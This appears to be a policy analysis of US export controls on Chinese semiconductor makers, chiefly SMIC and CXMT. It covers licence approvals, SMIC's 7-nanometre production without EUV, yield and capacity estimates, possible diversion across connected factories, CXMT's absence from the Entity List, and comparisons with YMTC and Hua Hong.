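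The word "uniquely" meant that the presumption covered very little. Drawing on public comments by TSMC, McCaul and Rubio wrote that SMIC could reuse nearly 95 percent of the tools it needed for chips below 10 nanometres from older generations. In their letter, published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020), they also noted that SMIC expected no material harm to its short-term operations. Industry sources told CSIS that reuse between the 14-nanometre and 10-nanometre generations was sometimes above 90 percent. CSIS concluded that EUV machines were almost the only goods the listing definitely blocked, and stopping those sales depended on the Dutch government.

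McCaul and Rubio wanted BIS to refuse any item "capable of producing" chips at 16 nanometres or below. That would have closed the gap, but it would also have covered most of the equipment in SMIC's 28-nanometre factories, because the same machines can make both kinds of chip. Limiting only advanced production would require rules about where the tools were used.

### The licences disclosed in 2021

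In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS data on licences approved between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021. Reuters had obtained the documents first, and Freifeld and Alper (2021) reported the figures in its article *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*.

| | Suppliers to SMIC | Suppliers to Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Licences approved | 188 | 113 |
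| Combined value | Nearly $42 billion | $61 billion |
| Share of applications approved | More than 90 percent | 69 percent |
| Licences for non-sensitive goods | 121 | 80 |

Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* counts 169 Huawei applications, which would make the approval rate 67 percent. Almost two-thirds of the SMIC licences were for "non-sensitive" goods, which needed a licence only because the buyer was on the Entity List. The remaining 67 covered more sensitive items.

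The licences' dollar values are a poor measure of what SMIC received. A licence permits sales but does not require them, and the Commerce Department said companies use only about half of the licences it grants. Licences also generally last four years. The SMIC licences granted in less than six months were worth nearly six times what SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's whole network would spend on foreign tools in 2024, so they cannot represent a normal half-year of deliveries.

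BIS objected that an "arbitrary snapshot" could not show how well its policy worked, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. This is a fair objection to the totals, but it is weaker against the approval rate, which fits other evidence. People in the industry told CSIS that companies truthfully wrote that a tool was not unique to advanced chips, and that officials approved the sale under the rule as worded.

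CSIS's sources said that officials became stricter after August 2021, rejecting nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced factories. But SMIC had already been buying heavily before and after its listing.

### A 7-nanometre chip without EUV

SMIC began offering 14-nanometre chips in 2019. By early 2020 it had started work on N+2, the process used to make Huawei's 2023 phone chip. An earlier 7-nanometre process, N+1, produced cryptocurrency-mining chips that were on sale by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense blocks of on-chip memory. Much of SMIC's work on these processes therefore came before the end-use controls of October 2022, and it could reuse nearly all the equipment from its 14-nanometre line.

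A DUV immersion machine cannot print the finest lines of a 7-nanometre chip close enough together in one exposure. With multipatterning, the factory splits the pattern into two or more with wider spacing. It prints and etches the first, coats the wafer again, and prints the next set of lines in the gaps. Each pass has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. The alignment error is called "overlay". Dutch and American controls on DUV machines are based partly on how small that error can be.

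TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so the method was known to work. But industry sources told CSIS in 2023 that about 50 percent of SMIC's chips were usable, whereas TSMC had reached 76 percent in its early 7-nanometre production in 2017.

CSIS assumed a price of $10,000 per wafer, roughly what Apple had paid TSMC, and 550 phone processors per wafer. On those assumptions, each working processor costs about $24 at a 76 percent yield and about $36 at 50 percent. Huawei can absorb the higher cost in an expensive phone, and the Chinese government can cover it with subsidies. CSIS calculated that $4.2 billion a year would pay for the entire output of a factory processing 35,000 wafers a month. Poor yields make SMIC's chips expensive and scarce, but a customer with state support can still buy them.

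*Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (McCaul, 2024) called the 7-nanometre breakthrough a "smoking gun" for a violation of export law. McCaul argued that if SMIC had followed its licences, the advanced factory would have lacked the American tools and parts it needed. CSIS agreed that SMIC was certainly using American technology, but found it less clear that anyone had broken the law. SMIC had bought much of its equipment legally, possibly along with a large stock of spare parts. American toolmakers had also supplied machines from Singapore and Malaysia that the rules did not then cover. Until the second half of 2023, SMIC could buy from Dutch and Japanese companies with few restrictions.

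Fuller (2023), a political economist at Copenhagen Business School, put more of the blame on BIS. A source close to American equipment makers told him that officials had approved licences widely in the year after October 2022, with little regard for their own technical standards. If so, stricter licensing might have slowed SMIC without any new rule. Fuller's account relies on anonymous sources, although he also pointed to a jump in Applied Materials' and Lam Research's sales to China in the third quarter of 2023.

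### From wafers to AI chips

SMIC's advanced production is mostly on one Shanghai campus, run by a subsidiary that American officials call SMIC South. The campus's first factory, SN1, could process 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 and 15,000 by the end of 2020. The second, SN2, housed the 7-nanometre work, and SMIC planned to expand it to 35,000 wafers a month. In 2023 an industry source estimated the two factories' combined capacity at 35,000 wafers a month, about a third of it for 7-nanometre chips. Others expected 50,000 by the end of 2024.

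These numbers can be converted into AI chips with one formula:

good dies per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield

CSIS estimated that a factory processing 35,000 wafers a month could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year, even at low yields. That is about 24 working chips per wafer. If an AI die measures 650 square millimetres, about 80 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so the estimate implies a yield of about 30 percent, though other assumptions give very different results.

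| Wafers per month for AI | Yield | Good dies per year |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 30 percent | 10.1 million |
| 35,000 | 50 percent | 16.8 million |
| 50,000 | 50 percent | 24 million |
| 11,700 | 30 percent | 3.4 million |
| 35,000 | 1.6 percent | 0.5 million |

The 11,700 wafers are a third of 2023 capacity, which is closer to what SMIC could use for 7-nanometre chips at the time. Even that figure assumes SMIC made no phone processors.

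The 1.6 percent yield comes from applying the phone-chip figure to an AI die with nearly six times the area of the phone processor. If defects land at random and half of the small dies escape them, the chance that a die six times as large escapes them is 0.5 to the sixth power, or about 1.6 percent. The true yield should be much higher, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off faulty parts of an AI chip and sell the rest. Still, a 50 percent yield on phone chips does not imply a yield near 50 percent on AI chips.

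Each Ascend 910C also needs two dies, which halves every figure in the last column if SMIC makes nothing else.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend processors for 2026 would require 3 million good dies if each processor contained two dies of this size. At a 30 percent yield, SMIC could make them from about 10,400 wafers a month. That would leave plenty of spare capacity, which fits Epoch's view that memory is the tighter limit. At a 10 percent yield, SMIC would need about 31,000 wafers a month, and its tools would matter as much as CXMT's memory.

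Outsiders have found it harder to learn SMIC's real yield. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* recounts that China's semiconductor industry association warned insiders in May 2024 not to give technical information to the media or outside consultants. There is better evidence about how small SMIC can make its transistors. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China* described SN1 as capable of 6-nanometre-class chips in December 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's transistor density is still only about half that of Nvidia's chips. SMIC has kept its advanced lines running through four years of end-use controls, but remains well behind TSMC.

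### The December 2024 rule

McCaul wrote that by November 2024 only SMIC South faced a presumption of denial, while the rest of the company had few or no restrictions. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote SMIC's entries in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), which assigns different terms to different SMIC companies.

| SMIC company | Licence policy | Footnote 5 |
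|---|---|---|
| Parent company | Presumption of denial; case-by-case review for 200 mm production | Yes |
| SMIC South, Shanghai | Presumption of denial | Yes |
| Two manufacturing companies in Beijing | Presumption of denial | Yes |
| Research company in Shanghai, newly listed | Presumption of denial | Yes |
| Manufacturing companies in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin | Presumption of denial, with some case-by-case review | No |
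| SMIC Holdings, SMIC Hong Kong, SJ Semiconductor and Ningbo Semiconductor | Presumption of denial, with some case-by-case review | No |

For the companies in the last two rows, officials review license applications case by case where the advanced-node rules call for it. These companies also don't have the footnote 5 designation, so they can buy foreign-made parts more freely.

A SMIC factory can face the strictest terms even if it makes no advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC's Beijing site produced chips from 28 to 180 nanometres, all outside the definition of advanced-node chips. BIS still applied a presumption of denial and footnote 5 to the site, saying it wanted to restrict foreign-made items that could support advanced production. Many tools work at both 28 and 7 nanometres, so what a factory could make later, or how it could help another factory, can matter more than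 what it makes now.

BIS gave a more specific reason for listing the Shanghai research company and a technology centre in Beijing. It said both had acquired or tried to acquire American tools or components that were at risk of being used for advanced chip production at listed companies' factories. This went further than McCaul's inference from the phone chip, although BIS did not identify the items or say that they had reached a production line.

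The same package created a licence exception for a "restricted fabrication facility", which lets exporters send less sensitive chipmaking equipment to an eligible listed factory without applying for a licence. Exporters must meet certain conditions, and the exception excludes the types of tool that BIS controls more tightly. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that the exception allows American companies to keep serving the market for older technology. BIS named Wuhan Xinxin, the YMTC subsidiary also known as XMC, as eligible. When BIS explained the changes to SMIC's entries, it described their licence review policies and did not mention the exception.

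John Moolenaar attacked this approach that week in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, reproduced in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (2024). He wrote that BIS was already struggling to keep up with Chinese companies that evaded its company listings, and was now trying to write rules for individual factories. In his example, SMIC's Beijing factories faced a presumption of denial, its Shanghai factories had an exemption for 200-millimetre production, and its Shenzhen factories had different terms again. He saw no national security reason for the differences and suspected that the industry had influenced them.

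The 200-millimetre exemption is probably narrower than Moolenaar feared. Tom's Hardware pointed out that some tools can process both 200- and 300-millimetre wafers, but the most critical ones handle only the larger size and so are not exempt. Moolenaar's complaint about complexity is stronger, because a supplier now has to know which SMIC company is buying, where the goods will go and which wafers they will process.

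Raja Krishnamoorthi, his Democratic counterpart on the committee, disagreed. He said the targeted measures would hurt China's ability to make advanced chips with military uses and hinder its AI development, according to Bloomberg.

### How tools and wafers could cross between sites

A rule that treats factories differently can fail if SMIC moves a machine after delivery. Fuller reported that SMIC ordered equipment for its older factories even when only the advanced Shanghai site could plausibly use it. Third-party vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for the Shanghai site. One vendor was next door to SMIC's Beijing factory.

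SMIC could also leave the machine in place and move the wafers. Some chip factories have a wafer bridge, an enclosed link that carries unfinished wafers between buildings. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of processing cycles, many of which use node-agnostic tools. A wafer could leave the restricted building, go through an etching or cleaning step next door, and return. The American tool would stay at its approved address, so an inspector who checked only its location would find nothing wrong.

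Drawing on SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, McCaul wrote that such a bridge connected SMIC South to a less restricted SMIC factory. BIS could therefore refuse a tool to one building and approve the same tool for the other. Moolenaar raised the same problem and accused BIS of creating a new loophole for connected factories. Exporters have to check for such connections, but their checks are limited by what they can learn about the site.

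The bridge proves only that SMIC had the opportunity. CSIS heard contradictory accounts. One industry source called illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant". Others said that rumours that complete machines had been diverted were entirely false, and that third parties, not American companies, had diverted the parts. SemiAnalysis had claimed that SMIC ordered tools for 28-nanometre production and used them for 7-nanometre production, but CSIS noted that no one had proved or disproved this.

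McCaul asked BIS to inspect every SMIC factory in China and to suspend all of the company's licences if Beijing refused a full audit. He doubted that exporters could do the checks themselves, because China restricts outside investigations and its government can legally order a company to hand over equipment. Inspections would be most useful for finding machines that have been moved. Inspectors would need production records or a permanent post in the factory to detect wafers crossing a bridge between buildings. BIS could avoid this problem by giving linked buildings the same terms, but that would also cut off any production of older chips in them.

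### The case for sparing older factories

In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had calibrated its controls to affect advanced chips without seriously disrupting global commercial supply chains, and it accepted that this made the rules more complicated. A ban on everything SMIC buys would also affect chips that have little to do with AI or weapons. Fuller noted, for example, that electric vehicles create large demand for older-generation chips.

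The other part of the case concerns American toolmakers, which complained of mounting costs and thought Japan and the Netherlands had protected their own companies better, according to American Affairs. If Washington blocks sales to an older factory and other suppliers fill the order, SMIC still gets its equipment and the American company loses revenue it might have spent on research.

Continued sales may also weaken demand for Chinese tools. Fuller suggested that if loose licensing became the norm, Chinese chipmakers might lose interest in buying from local suppliers, except for less critical machines where those suppliers could compete on price. That would slow the effort to replace American equipment, because Chinese toolmakers would gain less experience in working factories.

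Fuller's own figures cast some doubt on this. GTA, a state-controlled Chinese foundry that makes older chips, bought only 13.2 percent of its etching equipment from Lam Research and Tokyo Electron in the first ten months of 2022, and the rest from Chinese companies. Foreign suppliers' share had fallen by 45 percentage points since 2021, even though nearly all of that period came before the October 2022 controls. Government pressure and fear of future restrictions can push Chinese factories towards local suppliers even when they can still buy American tools. Selling to SMIC's older factories earns American toolmakers money, but it may only delay their replacement by Chinese suppliers.

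## CXMT: the memory maker that is not on the Entity List

Huawei's Ascend processors need memory as well as logic dies, and Huawei increasingly relies on CXMT for that memory. BIS has never put CXMT on the Entity List, although it listed YMTC, the other large Chinese memory maker, in 2022. Senators from both parties have urged the Commerce Department to add CXMT as well. It is unclear how much a listing would change, because controls on all Chinese factories already cover much of what CXMT buys.

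### Considered twice and still unlisted

In 2024 the Biden administration considered adding CXMT and 11 other Huawei suppliers to the Entity List, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’*. It then left CXMT out of the 140 entities it added that December. The Asia Group, a consultancy, called the omission notable in its memo *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The December controls also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time, and CXMT was trying to develop a Chinese version.

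Silicon UK relays a South China Morning Post report that Japanese influence helped keep CXMT off the Entity List, because Tokyo Electron, Japan's leading maker of chipmaking tools, is one of CXMT's major suppliers. China accounted for 45 percent of Tokyo Electron's sales between April and September 2024. The trade publication DIGITIMES heard a similar account from sources in China's supply chain. These sources may know what CXMT buys from Japan, but are less likely to know what the Japanese government told US officials.

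The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The December rules exempted chipmaking tools shipped from Japan, so Tokyo Electron could probably have kept supplying CXMT under Japanese licences after a listing. The greater risk for Tokyo Electron may have been political, since the exemption depended on Japan's cooperation.

By May 2025 the Commerce Department was again considering adding CXMT to the Entity List, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Rumored to Mull Adding DRAM Giant CXMT* (2025), which cites Reuters and the Financial Times. The timing was awkward because the United States and China had just agreed in Geneva to ease tariffs for 90 days. Sometime that year an interagency committee approved adding CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms. Reuters found that the Trump administration did not act on the approval because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing,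 as Stan recounts in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

CXMT's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that officials consider it harmless. The committee's approval is also weak evidence of any particular misconduct, because BIS normally publishes its reasons only when it lists a company.

CXMT was still not on the Entity List on 12 November 2026, when Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar it from the American market and deny it American technology. By then BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (Shepardson, 2026). BIS listed other companies later in November 2026, but not CXMT.

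### The senators' case for a listing

Two Republican senators, Jim Risch and Mike Crapo, and two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, had made the case in a letter to Lutnick on 12 May 2025 (Office of Senator Schumer, 2025). They wrote that HBM is essential for training large language models and running them at scale. By some estimates, CXMT was only three years behind the world leaders. It planned to produce HBM3 by early 2026 and the next version, HBM3E, soon afterwards.

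The senators expected China's military to benefit from the technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They noted that BIS had identified HBM as a chokepoint in AI hardware, and called CXMT's omission from the Entity List "increasingly untenable". They asked for CXMT to be added to the list and made subject to the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which they considered essential to stop it from using foreign technology to advance. They cited Huawei as proof that this approach works.

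Huawei is an imperfect precedent for CXMT. The 2020 rules hurt Huawei badly because it relied on foreign foundries. CXMT runs its own factories, so foreign suppliers can hurt it only by withholding tools, parts, materials and servicing.

The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands also limits what the senators' second request could achieve. Even a footnote 5 designation would not cover machines that Tokyo Electron ships from Japan or ASML ships from the Netherlands. To stop those shipments, the US would have to withdraw the exemption or persuade the two governments to block them, and Japan reportedly resisted even the first proposal to list CXMT.

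The senators did not discuss the controls that already applied to CXMT's factories. Those controls had led American suppliers to pull out staff three months before the letter.

### How BIS redefined advanced DRAM

Because the end-use control applies to unlisted factories too, CXMT's position depends on whether its memory meets the definition of "advanced".

The original definition, from October 2022, covered DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. But a memory array contains several sets of lines, some that select a row of cells and others that carry the data out, and their spacing can differ. A manufacturer can therefore argue about which lines count. CXMT, for example, reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall outside the limit.

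In December 2024 BIS began to measure the memory cell, the small structure that stores one bit. Friedman and O'Casey give the new limit as a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, with a separate limit on memory density. The old and new limits can be compared because the cell in a modern DRAM chip usually occupies about six times the square of the half-pitch:

cell area = 6 × half-pitch²

For a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, or 0.018 micrometres, this gives 0.00194 square micrometres. The cell-area limit was therefore almost as strict as the old one, but harder to dispute. A laboratory can open a chip and measure each cell's area without deciding which lines matter. Density is even easier to check, because it depends on the chip's capacity and size. Squire Patton Boggs explains that the new measures also account for three-dimensional stacking and other ways of increasing density.

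BIS tightened the controls again on 15 January 2025. The market research firm TrendForce judged in *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) that the controls now covered every CXMT manufacturing process, including G3, which was already in mass production, and the newer G4 and G4B. Chipmakers normally fit more memory into the same area with each generation, so a density limit that covers G3 will also cover its successors.

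This leaves CXMT with fewer ways to buy from American companies than SMIC, which is on the Entity List but can still seek case-by-case approval for its 200-millimetre lines. If TrendForce is right, CXMT has no older DRAM process that American companies can freely supply.

### The withdrawal of American engineers

American equipment suppliers began withdrawing staff from CXMT's factories in mid-February 2025. TrendForce expected the controls to reduce how many wafers CXMT could start and the share of chips that worked. It planned to lower its forecast of CXMT's memory output and expected the company to lose ground in DRAM for servers and phones. It also expected CXMT to take longer to develop DDR5 and LPDDR5X, recent types of memory for computers and mobile devices.

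Fujian Jinhua halted production after foreign engineers left, but CXMT kept operating. It was a more established company, and in 2023 it launched China's first LPDDR5 chips, which the phone makers Xiaomi and Transsion approved for use.

*CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 CXMT, still the fourth-largest DRAM maker, was trying to use a worldwide memory shortage to expand abroad. The controls did not cripple the company, but they may have slowed it. CXMT might have grown faster with American engineers on site, and high memory prices can keep even an inefficient factory profitable.

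### What a listing would add

According to slides from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters must treat two buildings that appear to be connected as a single facility unless BIS settles the question in an advisory opinion.

According to the same slides, the footnote 5 rule covers foreign-made items for footnote 5 companies and also for anyone at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM. If so, CXMT's advanced factories may already need a US licence to buy foreign-made parts, although the rule is usually described as letting unlisted factories buy them without one.

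The table compares CXMT's current position with two possible listings. It assumes that CXMT's factories make advanced-node DRAM, that the foreign-made goods are of a type the footnote 5 rule covers, and that those goods contain too little American content to trigger the de minimis rule.

| Sale to CXMT | Now | Ordinary listing | Listing with footnote 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tool for a DRAM factory | US licence | US licence | US licence |
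| Ordinary US goods for an office | Usually no licence | US licence | US licence |
| Japanese tool shipped from Japan | Japanese rules | Japanese rules | Japanese rules |
| Malaysian part for a DRAM factory | US licence on the slides' wording | US licence on the slides' wording | US licence |
| Malaysian part for another site | No licence | No licence | US licence |

For American tools, listing CXMT would mainly remove arguments about what the exporter knew and what the factory made. Suppliers would also know how officials were likely to judge their license applications, probably under a presumption of denial, as with YMTC. Both changes would make enforcement easier, but neither would stop a front company from ordering tools under another name.

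The better argument for listing CXMT is therefore that it would make enforcement simpler and firmer, rather than that the company is unregulated. A footnote 5 designation could do more than that if BIS does not apply the foreign-product rule to unlisted factories in practice. Its value would still depend heavily on Japan, because Tokyo Electron is an important supplier.

### High-bandwidth memory made in China

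The December 2024 rules gave HBM stacks their own export classification and brought them under the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced computing, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The United States can therefore require a licence for stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. BIS thereby cut Huawei off from its main foreign supplier and gave CXMT a customer with few lawful alternatives.

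CXMT's own sales to Huawei may also need a US licence, because Footnote 1 seems to cover memory that CXMT makes with American tools. But BIS has little power over a sale between two Chinese companies inside China. In practice, it can influence CXMT's output only through the supply of tools, parts and materials.

Making HBM takes more than making good DRAM. The manufacturer etches tiny holes through each die, fills them with metal to form vertical connections, and bonds several dies into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 95 percent chance of coming through intact, an eight-layer stack has a 0.95⁸, or 66 percent, chance of working. At 99 percent per layer, the figure rises to 92 percent. CXMT's rank in the general DRAM market is therefore a poor guide to how much HBM it can make.

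Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 gives a sense of the scale. It includes 240,000 Ascend processors with Chinese HBM, and Epoch assumes that Huawei receives 75 percent of CXMT's production. The relationship between stacks and processors is:

Huawei processors = stacks produced × Huawei's share ÷ stacks per processor

Suppose that each processor uses eight stacks and that all the Chinese HBM comes from CXMT. CXMT would then need to make 2.56 million good stacks. Huawei would receive 1.92 million of them, enough for 240,000 processors. The number of stacks in each processor makes a large difference:

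| Stacks per processor | CXMT stacks needed to match Epoch's estimate | Huawei processors from each extra million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.28 million | 187,500 |
| 6 | 1.92 million | 125,000 |
| 8 | 2.56 million | 93,750 |

These 240,000 processors make up 16 percent of Huawei's estimated output for the year. If each has the average computing power of an Ascend in Epoch's figures, together they match about 141,000 H100s. That is nearly 1.75 times the estimated capacity of the Horinger data centre, but only 0.6 percent of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

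CXMT is likely to matter more to Huawei in 2027, once the stockpile of foreign HBM used for 430,000 processors in 2026 is gone. If smugglers again bring in enough HBM for 80,000 processors, Chinese manufacturers will have to supply enough for 670,000, or 2.8 times as many as in 2026, to keep the total at 750,000.

This gives supporters of a listing a reason to push for it soon, since even delaying CXMT's expansion could reduce the number of Ascend chips with fast memory. But new restrictions cannot remove tools CXMT has already installed. They would affect production in 2027 mainly by limiting CXMT's access to spare parts, servicing and any machines still on order.

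Half of Huawei's expected output uses conventional memory, which is closer to CXMT's main business than HBM is. If CXMT also supplies much of that memory, counting only HBM stacks understates CXMT's importance to Huawei.

### The Pentagon designation and the lawsuit

The Pentagon put CXMT on its 1260H list in January 2025, a month after BIS left the company off the Entity List. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, joined the Pentagon's list at the same time and said its business was unaffected because the listing was different from sanctions or export controls, according to TrendForce.

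CXMT spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information to try to get the designation removed. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a notice that would have taken the company off the list, but withdrew it the same day. In June it kept CXMT on an updated list. The list had by then grown from 134 companies to 188, according to Global Times' *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper.

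CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August 2026 in the federal district court in Washington to challenge its designation as a "Chinese military company". It called the designation "arbitrary" and said the Pentagon had lacked evidence and violated its right to due process, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). It also said the Pentagon had not adequately explained why it changed its position between February and June. CXMT denies any affiliation with the Chinese military and says it designs and sells its chips for civilian and commercial use. The Pentagon declined to comment.

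CXMT disputes the phrase "military grade", which it says was behind its original designation. It says its chips follow the standards of JEDEC, the industry body whose specifications let memory from different manufacturers work in the same devices. Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting* adds that finding CXMT memory in Chinese military equipment would not prove that CXMT supplied the military directly. This is a reasonable answer to a claim about direct sales, but it is less useful against the June designation, which rests on CXMT's ties to the industry ministry and the state-assets commission.

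Mark Shi, a Shanghai compliance lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), said the case will test whether broad ties of that kind are enough to label a company as military-linked. He thought recent rulings involving three other Chinese firms, Hesai, DJI and WuXi AppTec, showed that judges were willing to examine the government's evidence and grant temporary relief. In July, Alibaba won a temporary reprieve from a lobbying restriction. But temporary relief for one company is weak evidence that another will win, and no ruling on CXMT's claims has been reported.

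A victory for CXMT would remove a barrier to defence contracts and repair some of the damage to its reputation. It would not make American tools easier to buy, and the purchasing ban in section 5949 would still apply. If CXMT lost, BIS would still have to decide separately whether to put it on the Entity List.

### The memory shortage

*The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) noted in August that demand for computing power has made electronic components scarce and driven up DRAM prices. This shortage makes a fourth large supplier valuable to computer and phone makers. AsiaOne reports that CXMT hopes to enter the United States in the long term, while Cotton wants Washington to keep it out.

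Cotton's two demands would have different effects. Adding CXMT to the Entity List would restrict what it can buy, but American companies could still buy its memory. A ban on its products would immediately give American buyers fewer choices, while CXMT could still acquire tools under the existing rules.

A sales ban alone would probably do CXMT little harm during a shortage. Standard DRAM is largely interchangeable, so the company could sell its chips to Chinese or other foreign customers, who would buy less from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. American buyers could then purchase some of the memory those customers no longer needed, although changing suppliers takes time and money. A ban would hurt CXMT more once memory was plentiful and the company had to compete for customers.

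If restrictions on tools worked, CXMT would make less DRAM than it otherwise would, so world supply would be lower and buyers everywhere would pay more. Cutting off spare parts might reduce output within months, but cancelling orders for new machines might not reduce supply until the shortage had eased. Supporters of tighter controls would see the lost production as the goal, since the same DRAM factories can support HBM production for Huawei.

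Their economic argument is that American companies could become dependent on CXMT. Cotton warned that CXMT "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority", and urged the government to stop it from gaining a stronger foothold in the global market. While prices are high, CXMT earns money to build factories that will still be there when demand falls. If it then cuts prices, as Fujian Jinhua reportedly did with older DRAM, Micron and the South Korean manufacturers could lose sales they need to pay for their next factories. American device makers that relied on CXMT would also be exposed to Chinese export restrictions.

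This danger is more remote while manufacturers can sell nearly everything they make, because CXMT's extra chips relieve the shortage more than they displace competitors. Device makers can limit their dependence on CXMT by keeping several suppliers, and the purchasing ban already protects federal agencies. The HBM argument is more immediate, since Huawei needs to replace its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2027.

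Officials could try to restrict HBM while leaving ordinary DRAM alone, and the countrywide controls on tools for making vertical connections already do some of this. That would disrupt the memory supply less than listing the whole company. But it would not affect Ascend chips that use conventional memory, and CXMT could still improve the DRAM dies that go into its HBM stacks. The January 2025 definition, which according to TrendForce covers even CXMT's established G3 process, already extends US policy beyond HBM to the company's ordinary business.

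## YMTC and Hua Hong: two comparison cases

YMTC, China's other large memory maker, offers a rough comparison for how CXMT would have fared on the Entity List. BIS listed YMTC in December 2022. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is a test of a different kind of restriction. In April 2026, BIS sent private letters to American toolmakers restricting sales to two Hua Hong plants, without listing the company.

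### What YMTC lost

YMTC makes NAND flash, a type of memory chip with cells stacked in layers. More layers let a chip store more data on the same area of silicon. In 2022 YMTC was producing 128-layer chips and moving quickly towards 232 layers and beyond, according to American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*. Apple was testing YMTC's memory for iPhones and iPads to be sold in China.

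YMTC's rapid progress and its subsidies from China's national chip fund worried American officials and chip companies. Officials also alleged that YMTC had supplied Huawei in breach of US rules, but as of early 2024 nobody had proved this. Critics in Congress called the Apple plan a security risk. Cybersecurity experts doubted that anyone would hide a back door in memory, a commodity that manufacturers constantly replace with newer versions.

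The October 2022 rules set the limit for NAND at 128 layers, which YMTC had already reached. They also restricted the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese factories, so Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research pulled their American staff out of YMTC. Two months later, YMTC's Entity List entry extended the licence requirement to everything under US jurisdiction. YMTC laid off thousands of employees in January 2023.

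The layoffs are clear evidence that YMTC was in trouble, but not that the listing caused it. The engineers had left before BIS listed the company, and the October rules already covered its most important tools. NAND prices were also falling worldwide. The national chip fund was under investigation for corruption, and the authorities had arrested several of its executives and Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of YMTC's original parent company, Tsinghua Unigroup.

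YMTC was also less able to fall back on older products than SMIC, which can sell 28-nanometre chips for years. Old generations of memory quickly lose their market, so manufacturers have to keep upgrading. In NAND, that means etching deeper holes through taller stacks, using the kind of equipment American companies sell.

YMTC nevertheless survived, and the listing did not stop it from supplying Huawei inside China. According to American Affairs, Huawei's Pura 70 phone, launched in 2024, contained YMTC memory that Huawei had probably packaged itself. The phone doesn't settle the earlier allegation, because it came out after the listing. It is also poor evidence of YMTC's output or market share.

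YMTC may also have gained state support. According to reports in early 2023, it was one of five companies that would get privileged access to government research, along with Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers Naura and AMEC. Beijing has not confirmed this. By then, nearly all leading Chinese chipmakers were working with domestic toolmakers to replace Western equipment, so YMTC's listing alone does not explain its efforts to do the same.

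### YMTC beside CXMT

| | YMTC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | NAND flash | DRAM |
| Limit set in October 2022 | 128 layers | 18-nanometre half-pitch |
| Response to that limit | Already making 128-layer chips | Reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall outside it |
| Suppliers withdrew staff | October 2022 | October 2022, and again from February 2025 |
| Entity List | Since December 2022 | Not listed |
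| Work on high-bandwidth memory | Through its subsidiary XMC, under footnote 5 since December 2024 | In its own name, without a listing |

The last row looks inconsistent. Rhodium Group wrote in December 2024 that the industry widely saw CXMT as China's leader in HBM, and that CXMT was rumoured to be making HBM2 in volume already. Yet BIS put its strictest designation for chipmaking tools on XMC, though it left XMC eligible for the restricted-facility exception. Rhodium Group thought BIS was relying on new controls on deep-etching tools to hold CXMT back.

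CXMT's revenue has since grown to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). In September, the company began mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

Much of this growth came from the DRAM shortage, so it can't all be credited to CXMT's absence from the Entity List. Cao Kanyu, CXMT's chief executive, cited higher prices as well as greater capacity and a faster ramp-up at its three factories. Even if the company had doubled its output in a year, its average revenue per unit would have had to rise about 3.6-fold for revenue to increase sevenfold. YMTC sells a different product at different prices, so comparing the two companies' revenues would not isolate the effect of the listing.

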